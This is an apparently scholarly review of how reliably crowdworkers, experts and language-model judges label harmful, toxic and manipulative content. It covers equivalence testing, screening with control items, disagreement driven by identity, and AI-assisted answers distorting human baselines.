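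Agreement with the annotators depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with them only 71.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.44). Much of the disagreement seems to come from GPT-5.4's low threshold for flagging text. When the models judged the same replies from 26 chatbots for hooks that prolong a conversation, GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3 percent and Claude 49.3 percent. On this rule, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 57.5 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 95 percent of the time. Claude also had an advantage because the team had revised the wording of the rules until Claude's judgments matched the team's.

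Despite these differences, all three models ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. A judge that is too strict with every chatbot can still rank them correctly, so agreement on individual replies matters less for ranking chatbots than for some other uses.

### Models and annotators with the same rulebook

Another kind of comparison measures only how consistent labels are, without checking them against a correct answer. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue that a one-paragraph definition of harassment leaves too many cases unresolved. At the technology company Cisco, they wrote a much longer definition for each category, with required elements, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment definition is more than 300 lines long.

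Annotators from the company's labelling operation and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) then applied these definitions to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI systems. The table shows how often three annotators, or the three models, disagreed among themselves about whether the user intended harm.

| Category | Three annotators | Three models |
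|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The models were more consistent in every category, but for harassment, the category closest to subtle harm, the gap is about two conversations. The large gap for non-violent crime is probably due largely to how annotators treated piracy. In about a hundred cases similar to a request to download a copyrighted movie for free, three of the four annotators did not flag the request, although the definition covers piracy. Berlin and Swanda attribute this to people relying on intuition instead of the written rules. They also found that annotators tended to choose only one category for a conversation when several applied.

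These results suggest that models apply a long rulebook more consistently than people do. They don't show that models recognise harm better, since three models that flagged nothing would also agree every time. Labels that follow a definition consistently can still differ from human judgment, as happened with harassment. The first version of the harassment definition excluded political criticism of public figures, and a model using it missed 26 conversations that people had labelled as harassment. All four annotators had flagged 23 of them, including 17 requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. After several revisions, sensitivity measured against the human labels rose from 35 to 52 percent, while specificity rose slightly, from 98.3 to 98.8 percent. Without the human labels, the team could not have measured how much harassment the rules were missing.

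Berlin and Swanda also tested the definitions on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. With the one-paragraph definition, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the full definition, they disagreed in 0.4. The full definition excludes fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI, and allows a flag only when every required element is unambiguously present. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flagging less, because two raters who rarely flag anything will agree on most conversations.

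The smallest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4 Nano, had trouble with the exclusions. In 93 percent of its disagreements with Claude, it flagged something that Claude did not. It treated fictional characters as real targets and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech, much like a worker who reacts to alarming words without considering how the writer uses them.

### Manipulation heard and read

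*Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic voices to turn movie dialogues into audio. Earlier annotators had read the dialogues and labelled them as manipulative or not. Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open model that accepts audio, judged 340 clips, of which 250 were manipulative.

Eight student volunteers labelled 100 dialogues, half of them manipulative, once as text and once as audio. These results compare their majority answers with the original labels.

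| Who judged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, text | 62% | 82% | 72% |
| Volunteers, audio | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, audio | 35% | 82% | 59% |

On audio, the volunteers and the model had similar balanced accuracy but made different mistakes. The volunteers flagged half of the dialogues and were barely better than chance. The model flagged far fewer and missed almost two thirds of the manipulative clips. Similarly, the crowd and the model in the YouTube study had equal accuracy but made opposite errors.

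The model's high specificity is partly due to how the team chose it. In early trials, Chen and colleagues found that two other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, often called harmless clips manipulative. They excluded both because so many false alarms would have made the analysis less useful. The result therefore applies to one cautious model, and a study of Gemini might have found the opposite tendency.

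The volunteers may have done poorly on audio because the original labels came from people who read the dialogues, and a synthetic voice can make a threatening line sound friendly. They judged only 50 harmless dialogues, so the margin of error for their specificity is about 14 percentage points. The volunteers and the model also judged different numbers of dialogues, with different proportions of manipulative ones, so the gap between 56 and 59 percent is weak evidence of which is better.

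### Comparing judgments without a correct answer

Some researchers reject the idea of a correct label for subtle discrimination and compare how people and models interpret it. In *Are Compliments Bad Now?*, Lagos Rojas, Genç and colleagues (2026) asked 135 people recruited through Prolific about ten short workplace dialogues. In one, a woman mentions that a memo hasn't arrived, and a male colleague replies, "Why don't you fax him a picture of yourself?" Eight dialogues came from accounts on a website where people report microaggressions, and two were neutral.

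Lagos Rojas and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each dialogue was to contain a gender microaggression, and to explain their rating. They gave the same definition and task to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all available by August 2025. They found that people and models differed significantly in both their ratings and their explanations. The models tended to name a type of harm with little reference to the situation. People, especially those who had experienced microaggressions at work, paid more attention to context and ambiguities.

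This design can show differences in interpretation but not whether models are too suspicious, because it has only two harmless dialogues, and these were probably easy since they also served as attention checks. An earlier study suggests that models may be too suspicious. According to Lagos Rojas and colleagues, Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated as unsafe some conversations that people considered harmless, particularly those with flattering stereotypes.

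Each model also rated every dialogue ten times, which shows how stable its ratings are. Unlike ratings from ten people, these ratings all share the same model's tendencies, so collecting more of them makes the estimate of that model's average more precise but does not show how other models would rate the dialogues.

An older study shows that resembling people isn't always a strength. Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, asked 104 people and four models whether everyday situations were sexist and why. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, all long outdated. GPT-3, the oldest, gave the most humanlike answers, partly because it was as inconsistent as the participants were. It sometimes claimed to be a woman and described personal experiences. The team had to discard 74 of GPT-3's 303 answers as nonsensical or incomplete, and 209 of the 516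 answers from people, but none from the newer models.

### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

The lack of a significant difference between a model and a group of workers does not show that they are equally good, though researchers sometimes draw that conclusion. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and measures how hard the data are to reconcile with that assumption. A small study will often miss a difference that exists.

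For example, suppose workers judge about 80 percent of comments correctly and a model about 70 percent, which means the model makes about 50 percent more mistakes. If each judges a separate set of 50 comments, an ordinary significance test will detect the difference only about one time in five. With 500 comments each, the test would detect it about 95 percent of the time.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large:

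H₀: |model − workers| ≥ margin

They first test whether they can rule out that the model is worse than the workers by the margin or more, and then whether they can rule out that it is better by the margin or more. They can call the two equivalent only if both tests succeed. At the usual 5 percent level, this amounts to checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. With this method, a small study usually fails to show equivalence, as it should. If a model and the workers are both right 80 percent of the time, each must label about 1,100 comments for an 80 percent chance of showing that they are within 5 percentage points of each other. With a margin of 10 points, about 270 each are enough.

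In Huang and colleagues' first study, the judge agreed with people 2.2 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other, with a 90 percent interval from about 7.9 points less to 3.4 points more. In the second study, the judge agreed 4.4 points less often, with an interval from 9.1 points less to 0.2 more. Both studies would support equivalence within a margin of 10 points, but not within 5.

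These intervals account for chance in the choice of replies, but not in the choice of annotators. The human figure in each study comes from only three pairs of annotators, whose kappas ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 in the first study. With another three pairs, the standard that the judge had to meet could have been noticeably higher or lower. Solving this problem would require more annotators rather than more replies.

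### Replacing one rater in a group

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) apply equivalence testing to a whole group of raters. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, replace one person with a model, and calculate alpha again. They do this for each person in turn and repeat the process on many random resamples of the items. They set the equivalence margin to a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

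They tried the method with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on movie ratings and the truthfulness of political statements. Neither task concerns harm, but the results show how the method behaves.

| | Movie ratings | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random answers | 0.164 | 0.090 |
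| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger of the two p-values for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The model passed on movie ratings and failed on political statements, although alpha barely changed in either case. It failed partly because the margin for political statements varied widely between runs and was sometimes very small. The failure means that the data were not good enough to establish equivalence; it does not show that the model rated the statements worse than people did.

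A more serious problem is that random answers also made little difference on the political statements. They lowered alpha by 0.008, well inside the average margin of 0.034. They still failed the test (p = 0.092), but a version with a steadier margin might have accepted them as equivalent to a person. In a group of three people who all judge the same items, one person is involved in two thirds of the pairs that alpha compares, but in a group of 43 the share is under 5 percent, so even a useless replacement hardly changes the result. He and colleagues show mathematically that the effect of a replacement shrinks as the group grows. A margin based on the difference between two whole groups does not shrink in the same way.

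Another weakness of the p-values is that their formula treats each resample as a new observation, so running more resamples can make the test easier to pass, even with no new labels.

The alternative annotator test avoids this dilution by comparing the model with each person directly. Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed it in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), and it needs at least three annotators. The researcher leaves one annotator out and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person is closer to the answers of the remaining annotators. The model scores a point if it is at least as close as the person, and the person scores a point if they are at least as close as the model, so a tie gives both a point. The null hypothesis is that the model falls short by a set margin, ε, or more:

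H₀: model's share of points ≤ person's share of points − ε

The researcher tests this for every annotator, correcting for multiple tests, and the model passes if the null hypothesis is rejected for at least half of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts, because replacing an expert saves more money and effort.

Unlike the equivalence test, this test checks only that the model is not much worse, so a model that is clearly better also passes. Suppose the model scores a point on 85 percent of the items and the person on 90 percent. The shortfall of 0.05 is within the margin for crowdworkers, but showing this reliably would take about 270 items. With only 100, p is about 0.16 before any correction.

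The test measures closeness to the other annotators, so a model that shares their mistakes has an advantage over a person who doesn't. The test is also easier to pass when the annotators are careless, because someone who answers at random will rarely be closer to the rest of the group than a reasonable model is. A model could therefore pass against a poorly screened crowd and fail against a carefully screened one with the same answers.

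## Whether screening removes mistakes or legitimate disagreement

Ten crowdworkers rated the Wikipedia comment "Shush sweetie, the adults are talking". Five called it toxic, two called it healthy, and three chose the neutral option. Balayn and Bozzon, who give this example, attribute the disagreement to missing context, since the workers didn't know who was speaking to whom. A researcher who used this comment as a yes-or-no test question would fail half of the ten, whichever answer counted as correct. Whether those five made a mistake depends on what the researcher wants the labels to represent.

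### Written rules and personal opinions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write guidelines that set out one view of what counts as harmful and ask workers to apply them. The researchers don't have to believe that it is the only reasonable view. A social media company, for example, needs labels that follow its own content policy. If two workers disagree, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the researchers can try to fix either problem. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them.

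In descriptive annotation, researchers ask workers what they personally think, as in an opinion survey. The spread of answers is part of the result, and reducing it to a majority vote discards what the researchers set out to measure. Agreement statistics can at best show how subjective the task is, not how well workers did it. But without a correct answer, researchers can't easily tell a sincere minority opinion from a mistake.

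Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they argue that researchers should choose one. They showed how much the choice matters by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidelines | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
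| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Members of the control group agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinions, and the two groups disagreed about similar posts. A short definition therefore seems to leave workers relying on their own views. Many crowdworker studies provide little more than a short definition. Price and colleagues, for instance, relied on workers' intuitions and brief explanations, but removed workers who too often contradicted the team's answers on test comments. This mixes the two approaches, although it does less harm if the test comments are as clear as the team intended.

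The experiment measured consistency rather than correctness. Even detailed guidelines leave gaps that workers must fill with their own judgment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record both the label and the guideline they applied to each item. When a worker fails a test question, this record could show whether they overlooked a rule or interpreted it differently.

### How identity and attitudes affect ratings

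Supporters of the descriptive approach point to evidence that people's answers vary with who they are and what they believe. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words without attacking any group. Participants also answered questions about their attitudes, and the survey included three attention checks.

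Participants' attitudes were strongly related to how offensive they found the prejudiced posts, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in participants' average ratings). Those who considered hate speech harmful found them more offensive (0.45). Black participants gave slightly higher ratings than white participants (3.85 versus 3.59 on a five-point scale).

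The pattern was different for the other posts. People with more traditional values found the swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), even though one of the posts only complained about mosquito bites. Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. Race alone would therefore be a fairly weak predictor of a worker's answers. There were only five posts of each kind, so these correlations may also depend on the particular posts chosen.

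A larger comparison also found modest overall differences between groups. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of raters from neither group. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. The LGBTQ pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were only about 4 percent higher than the control pool's, and the African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool. The largest gap was for threats, where the African American pool's odds were about 40 percent higher.

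Small average differences can hide large ones on particular comments, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. One commenter pointedly noted that a news story hadn't mentioned that a killer was Black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another person wrote, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters called this toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did.

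Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, so some may be due to chance. If every comment divided readers evenly, two groups of five from the same population would give opposite unanimous answers on about 50 of the 25,500 comments. Average toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12 percent of comments, but the study had no second control pool to show how often chance alone would produce such a gap. Differences in knowledge are still a plausible explanation for the examples, since someone who has seen the insinuation about the killer before would notice it more easily.

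In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 Mechanical Turk workers to rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan. With other factors held constant, workers who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic. If a non-LGBTQ+ worker had a 30 percent chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ worker would have about a 41 percent chance.

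Kumar and colleagues found that when Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxicity, rated content as 90 percent likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. A researcher who used such scores as an answer key would mark about half of these judgments wrong. Perspective's scores may have been too high, so this doesn't show that all the dissenters had a considered opinion. They also found some form of disagreement on 85 percent of the comments, but they had deliberately chosen more comments from the score ranges where people disagreed most.

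Their attention check asked participants to recall the term used throughout the survey, "toxic". Participants could pass it whatever they thought of the comments, so it was less likely than a test question to remove people who sincerely disagreed.

### Disagreement about chatbot safety

The same problem arises when people judge what chatbots write. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, includes a short conversation in which a user says they are fine. The chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to say whether this was unsafe for any reason. The reply could sound considerate or sulky, and someone who worries about chatbots that make users feel guilty might flag it.

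The conversation comes from the larger of two datasets that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study such differences (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). For the smaller one, 123 people in the United States all judged the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. The team removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, but the remaining 104 still disagreed often.

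A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The crowd's majority differed from the expert label on 34 percent of the conversations. Only the expert considered 30 percent unsafe, and only the crowd considered 4 percent unsafe. If the experts marked half of the conversations as unsafe, which is roughly what the sampling aimed for, the majority had a sensitivity of 40 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. This crowd was far more lenient than the crowds that flagged nearly every sexism entry or most YouTube videos.

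Majority voting may have contributed to this. About a third of individual ratings were "unsafe", but a conversation that 40 percent of raters call unsafe still gets the majority label "safe". The experts also write guidelines for other raters, so they may have applied a company standard that the crowd had never learned. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to separate sincere differences from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

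Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to do this with the same 350 conversations. They described each conversation with simple features, such as "the model changes the subject", and looked for rules that predicted each rater's labels. They then compared these rules with rules fitted to the expert labels.

Some raters flagged conversations because the user wrote something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was safe. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding, since the task was to judge the reply. Other raters flagged replies that dodged a harmful remark instead of rejecting it, or that asked a follow-up question about it. The expert labels counted these replies as safe, but the guidelines didn't clearly cover them. Oesterling and colleagues think the stricter view of dodging has merit.

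All of these raters would fail a test question about such a conversation by giving the same wrong answer, although only some had misunderstood the task. The fitted rules can suggest why someone gave an answer but can't prove it. With hundreds of possible features and only 350 conversations, some of the rules may also fit by chance.

### Telling carelessness from interpretation

Balayn and Bozzon distinguish three kinds of worker who disagree with the majority on subjective tasks: spammers, people who make occasional mistakes, and people who interpret the text differently. They want to remove spam and mistakes but keep the different interpretations. Filtering by agreement with the majority can't do this, because it treats every disagreement as the same kind of error.

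They tested whether CrowdTruth, a set of quality measures that accounts for disagreement, could do better. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) explains that even good workers can disagree when a sentence is unclear or the set of labels is ambiguous. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) therefore scores workers, items and labels together to avoid confusing workers' carelessness with ambiguity in the items.

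For a yes-or-no question, an item's score is the share of pairs of workers who gave the same answer, with more weight on pairs of reliable workers:

item score = sum of *wᵢwⱼ* over pairs that agree / sum of *wᵢwⱼ* over all pairs

Here *wᵢ* and *wⱼ* are the two workers' quality scores. A worker's score depends on how often they agree with others, with more weight on clear items. The calculation starts with equal scores and repeats until they settle. Ten workers, who form 45 pairs, split five to five on whether the comment "Shush sweetie" was toxic. Twenty pairs agree, so the comment's first score is 20/45, or 0.44, compared with 1 for a comment on which all ten agree. Disagreeing with others about "Shush sweetie" would therefore lower a worker's quality score only a little.

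Balayn and Bozzon applied CrowdTruth to ratings of 100,000 Wikipedia comments from Wulczyn and colleagues' project. They manually checked the labels of 60 workers with very high or very low scores. When they grouped "toxic" and "very toxic" together against all other answers, the scores typically differed from their own assessment by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the original five answers, the typical difference was 0.56. The small difference with grouped answers is partly due to the choice of workers, since those with extreme scores are the easiest to classify.

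CrowdTruth identified spammers well but couldn't distinguish occasional mistakes from valid minority judgments. Balayn and Bozzon considered this acceptable because it affected only 2.33 percent of workers. After removing the spammers, they found that only 10.5 percent of workers always agreed with the majority, and they concluded that the majority label doesn't represent most individuals. But always agreeing is a demanding standard when workers rated about 285 comments each on average. Someone who shared the majority's views but made mistakes on 1 percent of comments would agree on all 285 only about 6 percent of the time. Their finding that 51 percent of workers disagreed with the majority around 15 percent of the time is better evidence, because occasional mistakes are less likely to explain that much disagreement.

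CrowdTruth also has trouble with harm that most people miss. If nine of ten workers overlook an insinuation and one notices it, 36 of the 45 pairs of workers agree and the comment scores 0.80. The method then treats the comment as fairly clear and lowers the score of the worker who noticed the insinuation. Its protection for workers who disagree about comments that divide the crowd therefore doesn't extend to workers who know something that hardly anyone else does.

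Another way to find occasional mistakes is to show workers the same item twice. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, did this while labelling 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic as sexist or not. For each dialect, three native speakers recruited through Prolific labelled all the comments. Their detailed guidelines included examples of eight types of sexism and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist.

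When the annotators judged a comment a second time, they changed their answer in 6.6 percent of cases. All three gave the same label to 65.9 percent of the comments, and one annotator differed from the other two on the rest, so two annotators disagreed on about 23 percent of comments on average. That is more than three times the rate at which they changed their own answers. Occasional slips can't explain most of this gap, although each person judged only 32 comments twice and may have remembered some of them.

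The differences were largest in the Moroccan group, where one annotator labelled 33 percent of the comments sexist and another labelled 55 percent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 22 percent of the comments. Detailed guidelines produced less agreement in this study than in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53 compared with 0.78. One possible reason is that Bazaid and Zubiaga chose videos on topics that provoke arguments about gender, which may have made many of the comments hard to classify.

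Workers can give stable answers because they consistently misunderstand the instructions, so stability alone doesn't make a disagreement legitimate. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) suggests that giving raters more context, time or expertise should reduce disagreement due to misunderstanding, but not disagreement due to different beliefs. If workers still disagree about "Shush sweetie" when they know who wrote it and to whom, missing context doesn't fully explain their disagreement.

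### When experts disagree

Replacing crowdworkers with experts doesn't always help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After practising together in a 90-minute session, the psychiatrists rated each response on five-point scales for eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm.

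The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and researchers commonly consider anything below 0.40 poor. Responses about suicide and self-harm were among those raters disagreed about most.

The lowest figure was for whether the chatbot made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high rating required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to provide therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied a clear standard, so removing either psychiatrist as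 unreliable would have settled the disagreement by choosing one standard over the other.

Conflicting standards explain only part of the low reliability. When most responses get similar ratings, even moderate disagreements produce a low intraclass correlation, because there is little real variation to detect. The ratings were typically about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. Supporters of prescriptive annotation would point out that a written rule about reminders would also have removed much of the disagreement about limits, though someone would still have had to decide what the rule should be.

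### Items that are harmless only to some readers

These results raise an objection to negative controls. A worker who flags an item that the researcher calls harmless may know something the researcher doesn't. A researcher who shared the control pool's views might have used the comment about the Black killer as a negative control, and all five African American raters would have failed it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) argues that lived experience can be a form of expertise, but that requesters often choose workers by quality metrics instead. It cites a study of Twitter images posted by young people involved in gangs in Chicago. Local people with ties to the community interpreted the images very differently from social work graduate students who had trained for the task.

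A few contested controls are enough to exclude many people. Suppose members of a group flag 10 percent of the comments that everyone considers harmless and 80 percent of those that only outsiders consider harmless. To pass, they must leave at least 8 of 10 controls unflagged.

| Contested controls among the 10 | Group members who pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 5 | 4% |

Outsiders who flag 10 percent of both kinds would pass 93 percent of the time in every row. With five contested controls, the screening would remove almost every member of the group and leave a crowd that agreed with the researcher.

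The objection doesn't apply to every failed control. The raters who flagged the comment about fear for gay relatives probably misread it, and negative controls are meant to find such errors. If the guidelines clearly cover a case, a worker who ignores them has also made a mistake by the study's standard. The worker's view may still be reasonable, but then the objection is to the rule rather than to the screening.

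Researchers can avoid most of the problem by using only controls that the relevant groups agree are harmless. Goyal and colleagues came close to this. They required raters to get at least 75 percent of the screening questions right, but left out ambiguous examples about African American and LGBTQ people to avoid imposing an answer. The differences between the pools therefore appeared among people who had all passed the same screening.

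Agreement is hard to establish with a small panel. If 30 percent of a group would find a comment harmful, five members chosen at random would all call it harmless 17 percent of the time. With 20 members, this would happen less than one time in a thousand. Researchers must also decide which groups to ask. Sap and colleagues found that attitudes can matter much more than race, so people who share an identity may still disagree.

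The greater drawback is that items on which everyone agrees tend to be easy. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 clear test comments among the real ones, half of them sexist and half not. Individual annotators got between 95.3 and 100 percent of them right, and the majority got every one right. But the same annotators disagreed on a third of all comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga acknowledge that the clear cases "do not test the boundary".

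A researcher can screen workers using only control items with clear answers, and use contested comments to study how the remaining workers differ. The researcher could report results on the contested comments separately for each group of workers, because no single accuracy figure would be fair to all of them.

### One model scored against two groups

A model's accuracy can also depend on whose labels count as correct. Suppose 200 comments mention a group. Members of that group and outsiders each label the comments by majority vote, and the two sets of labels differ on 40. The table shows how many comments of each kind a model flags and how many a worker from the group flags.

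| Comments | Number | Model flags | Worker flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful to both | 40 | 36 | 34 |
| Harmful only to members | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Harmful only to outsiders | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless to both | 120 | 6 | 12 |

The members label 70 comments as harmful, and the model flags 36 + 6 = 42 of them, a sensitivity of 60 percent. The outsiders label 50 as harmful, and the model flags 36 + 8 = 44 of them, a sensitivity of 88 percent. The same calculation for harmless comments gives the following results.

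| Reference labels | Model: sensitivity, specificity | Model: balanced accuracy | Worker: sensitivity, specificity | Worker: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60%, 89% | 75% | 83%, 89% | 86% |
| Outsiders | 88%, 92% | 90% | 72%, 76% | 74% |
| Only comments where both agree | 90%, 95% | 92.5% | 85%, 90% | 87.5% |

The worker beats the model by 11 points on the members' labels and loses by 16 on the outsiders', although neither has changed any answers. If outsiders made up most of the crowd, a majority label would usually follow their view and the model would appear better. Leaving out the contested comments also favours the model, because it removes the 30 comments on which the worker's knowledge made the most difference.

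Sap and colleagues looked for a similar effect by comparing Perspective's scores with different people's ratings of the same posts. For posts that expressed prejudice against Black people, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the scale of racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056). For posts in African American English, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with women's racism ratings than with men's, and that difference of 0.22 was clearer (p < 0.001).

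Bazaid and Zubiaga found that two models with similar scores against the majority label can make opposite mistakes. On the three dialects combined, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra reached a macro-F1 of 0.80, and AraBERT, a smaller model they trained on the labelled comments, reached 0.77. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles, while AraBERT missed implicit sexism. One Moroccan annotator called 55 percent of the comments sexist and another called 33 percent sexist, even though both did well on the clear test comments. GPT-5.6 Terra would probably score higher against the first annotator's labels than against the second's.

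## Whether the answers still come from people

A worker who pastes a comment into a chatbot and submits the output gives the researcher a model's answer instead of a person's. This is especially damaging to a human baseline, because the researcher ends up comparing a model partly with people and partly with another model.

### How AI use changes a baseline

If *c* is the share of answers that come from AI, then

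observed accuracy = (1 − *c*) × human accuracy + *c* × AI accuracy

Suppose workers on their own label 74.5 percent of comments correctly and the tested model labels 80 percent correctly. The researcher will treat the two as equivalent if they are within 5 percentage points, so the true gap of 5.5 points is too large. But if workers get 10 percent of their answers from the same model, they appear to score 0.9 × 74.5 + 0.1 × 80 = 75.05 percent. The measured gap shrinks to 4.95 points, and a large enough study would wrongly find the two equivalent.

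When workers use the tested model itself, the gap shrinks by exactly the fraction *c*. If *c* is 1 percent, a gap of 5.5 points shrinks to about 5.4, which matters only when a result is very close to the margin.

Majority votes can magnify the effect of AI use. Suppose people are right 60 percent of the time and the model 90 percent, people's errors are independent, and all assisted workers get the same answer from the model. Without AI use, a majority of three workers is right 64.8 percent of the time. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of coming from the model, this rises to 69.0 percent. The gap with the model shrinks by 17 percent for the majority, compared with 10 percent for a single worker, because one assisted worker often casts the deciding vote.

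The formula also applies to sensitivity and specificity separately, and AI use doesn't always raise them. If workers copied a model with a low threshold for flagging text, people would seem more inclined to flag text than they are.

The damage is greater when the workers' answers also serve as the reference label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) had five people label each quotation in a subjective task and accepted a label if at least three chose it. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against labels from people working alone, and 0.79 against labels from people who had help from GPT. Some of that help may have corrected real mistakes, but the higher score partly measures GPT-4's agreement with GPT's suggestions.

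Some baselines deliberately allow AI use. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let 424 Prolific workers look up information with AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. The resulting score measures how people perform with AI tools. The formula can't recover what they would have scored without AI, because many answers may be partly human and partly AI.

### Why harmless test questions offer little protection

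Researchers can use negative controls to identify workers who flag too much, but a worker who copies a model that answers the controls correctly looks the same as a careful reader. In the trial of chatbot requests by Cui and colleagues, individual workers left 72 to 77 percent of the safe requests unflagged, while a panel of models left 96 percent. If a researcher used similar requests as controls and admitted anyone who got at least 9 of 10 right, an unassisted worker with a specificity of 75 percent would pass 24 percent of the time, and a worker who copied the panel's answers would pass 94 percent of the time. If 5 percent of the candidates copied, about 17 percent of those admitted would be copying. Requiring 10 out of 10 would raise that share to 38 percent.

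Adding harmful test questions doesn't help identify workers who use a chatbot if the chatbot also answers those questions better than people do. Control questions still catch workers who answer at random and workers whose chatbot flags harmless text more often than an ordinary reader would.

Workers don't always use AI where it would help them pass a screening test. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave people a survey about drones that included a multiple-choice comprehension question. Only 67.4 percent of the suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 90.9 percent of the others. All three chatbots the researchers tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that the AI users had help with the written answers and clicked through the rest without much attention. Screening on accuracy would have removed a larger share of them than of the other participants. Such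 screening favours workers who use AI only if they also use it to make the judgments.

### How often workers use AI

The most direct measurement comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they could see what each worker had asked ChatGPT while a study was open. They counted a submission as assisted if ChatGPT's output answered or materially contributed to a response. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 7,100 (1.00 percent) were assisted, and the rate did not detectably rise over time.

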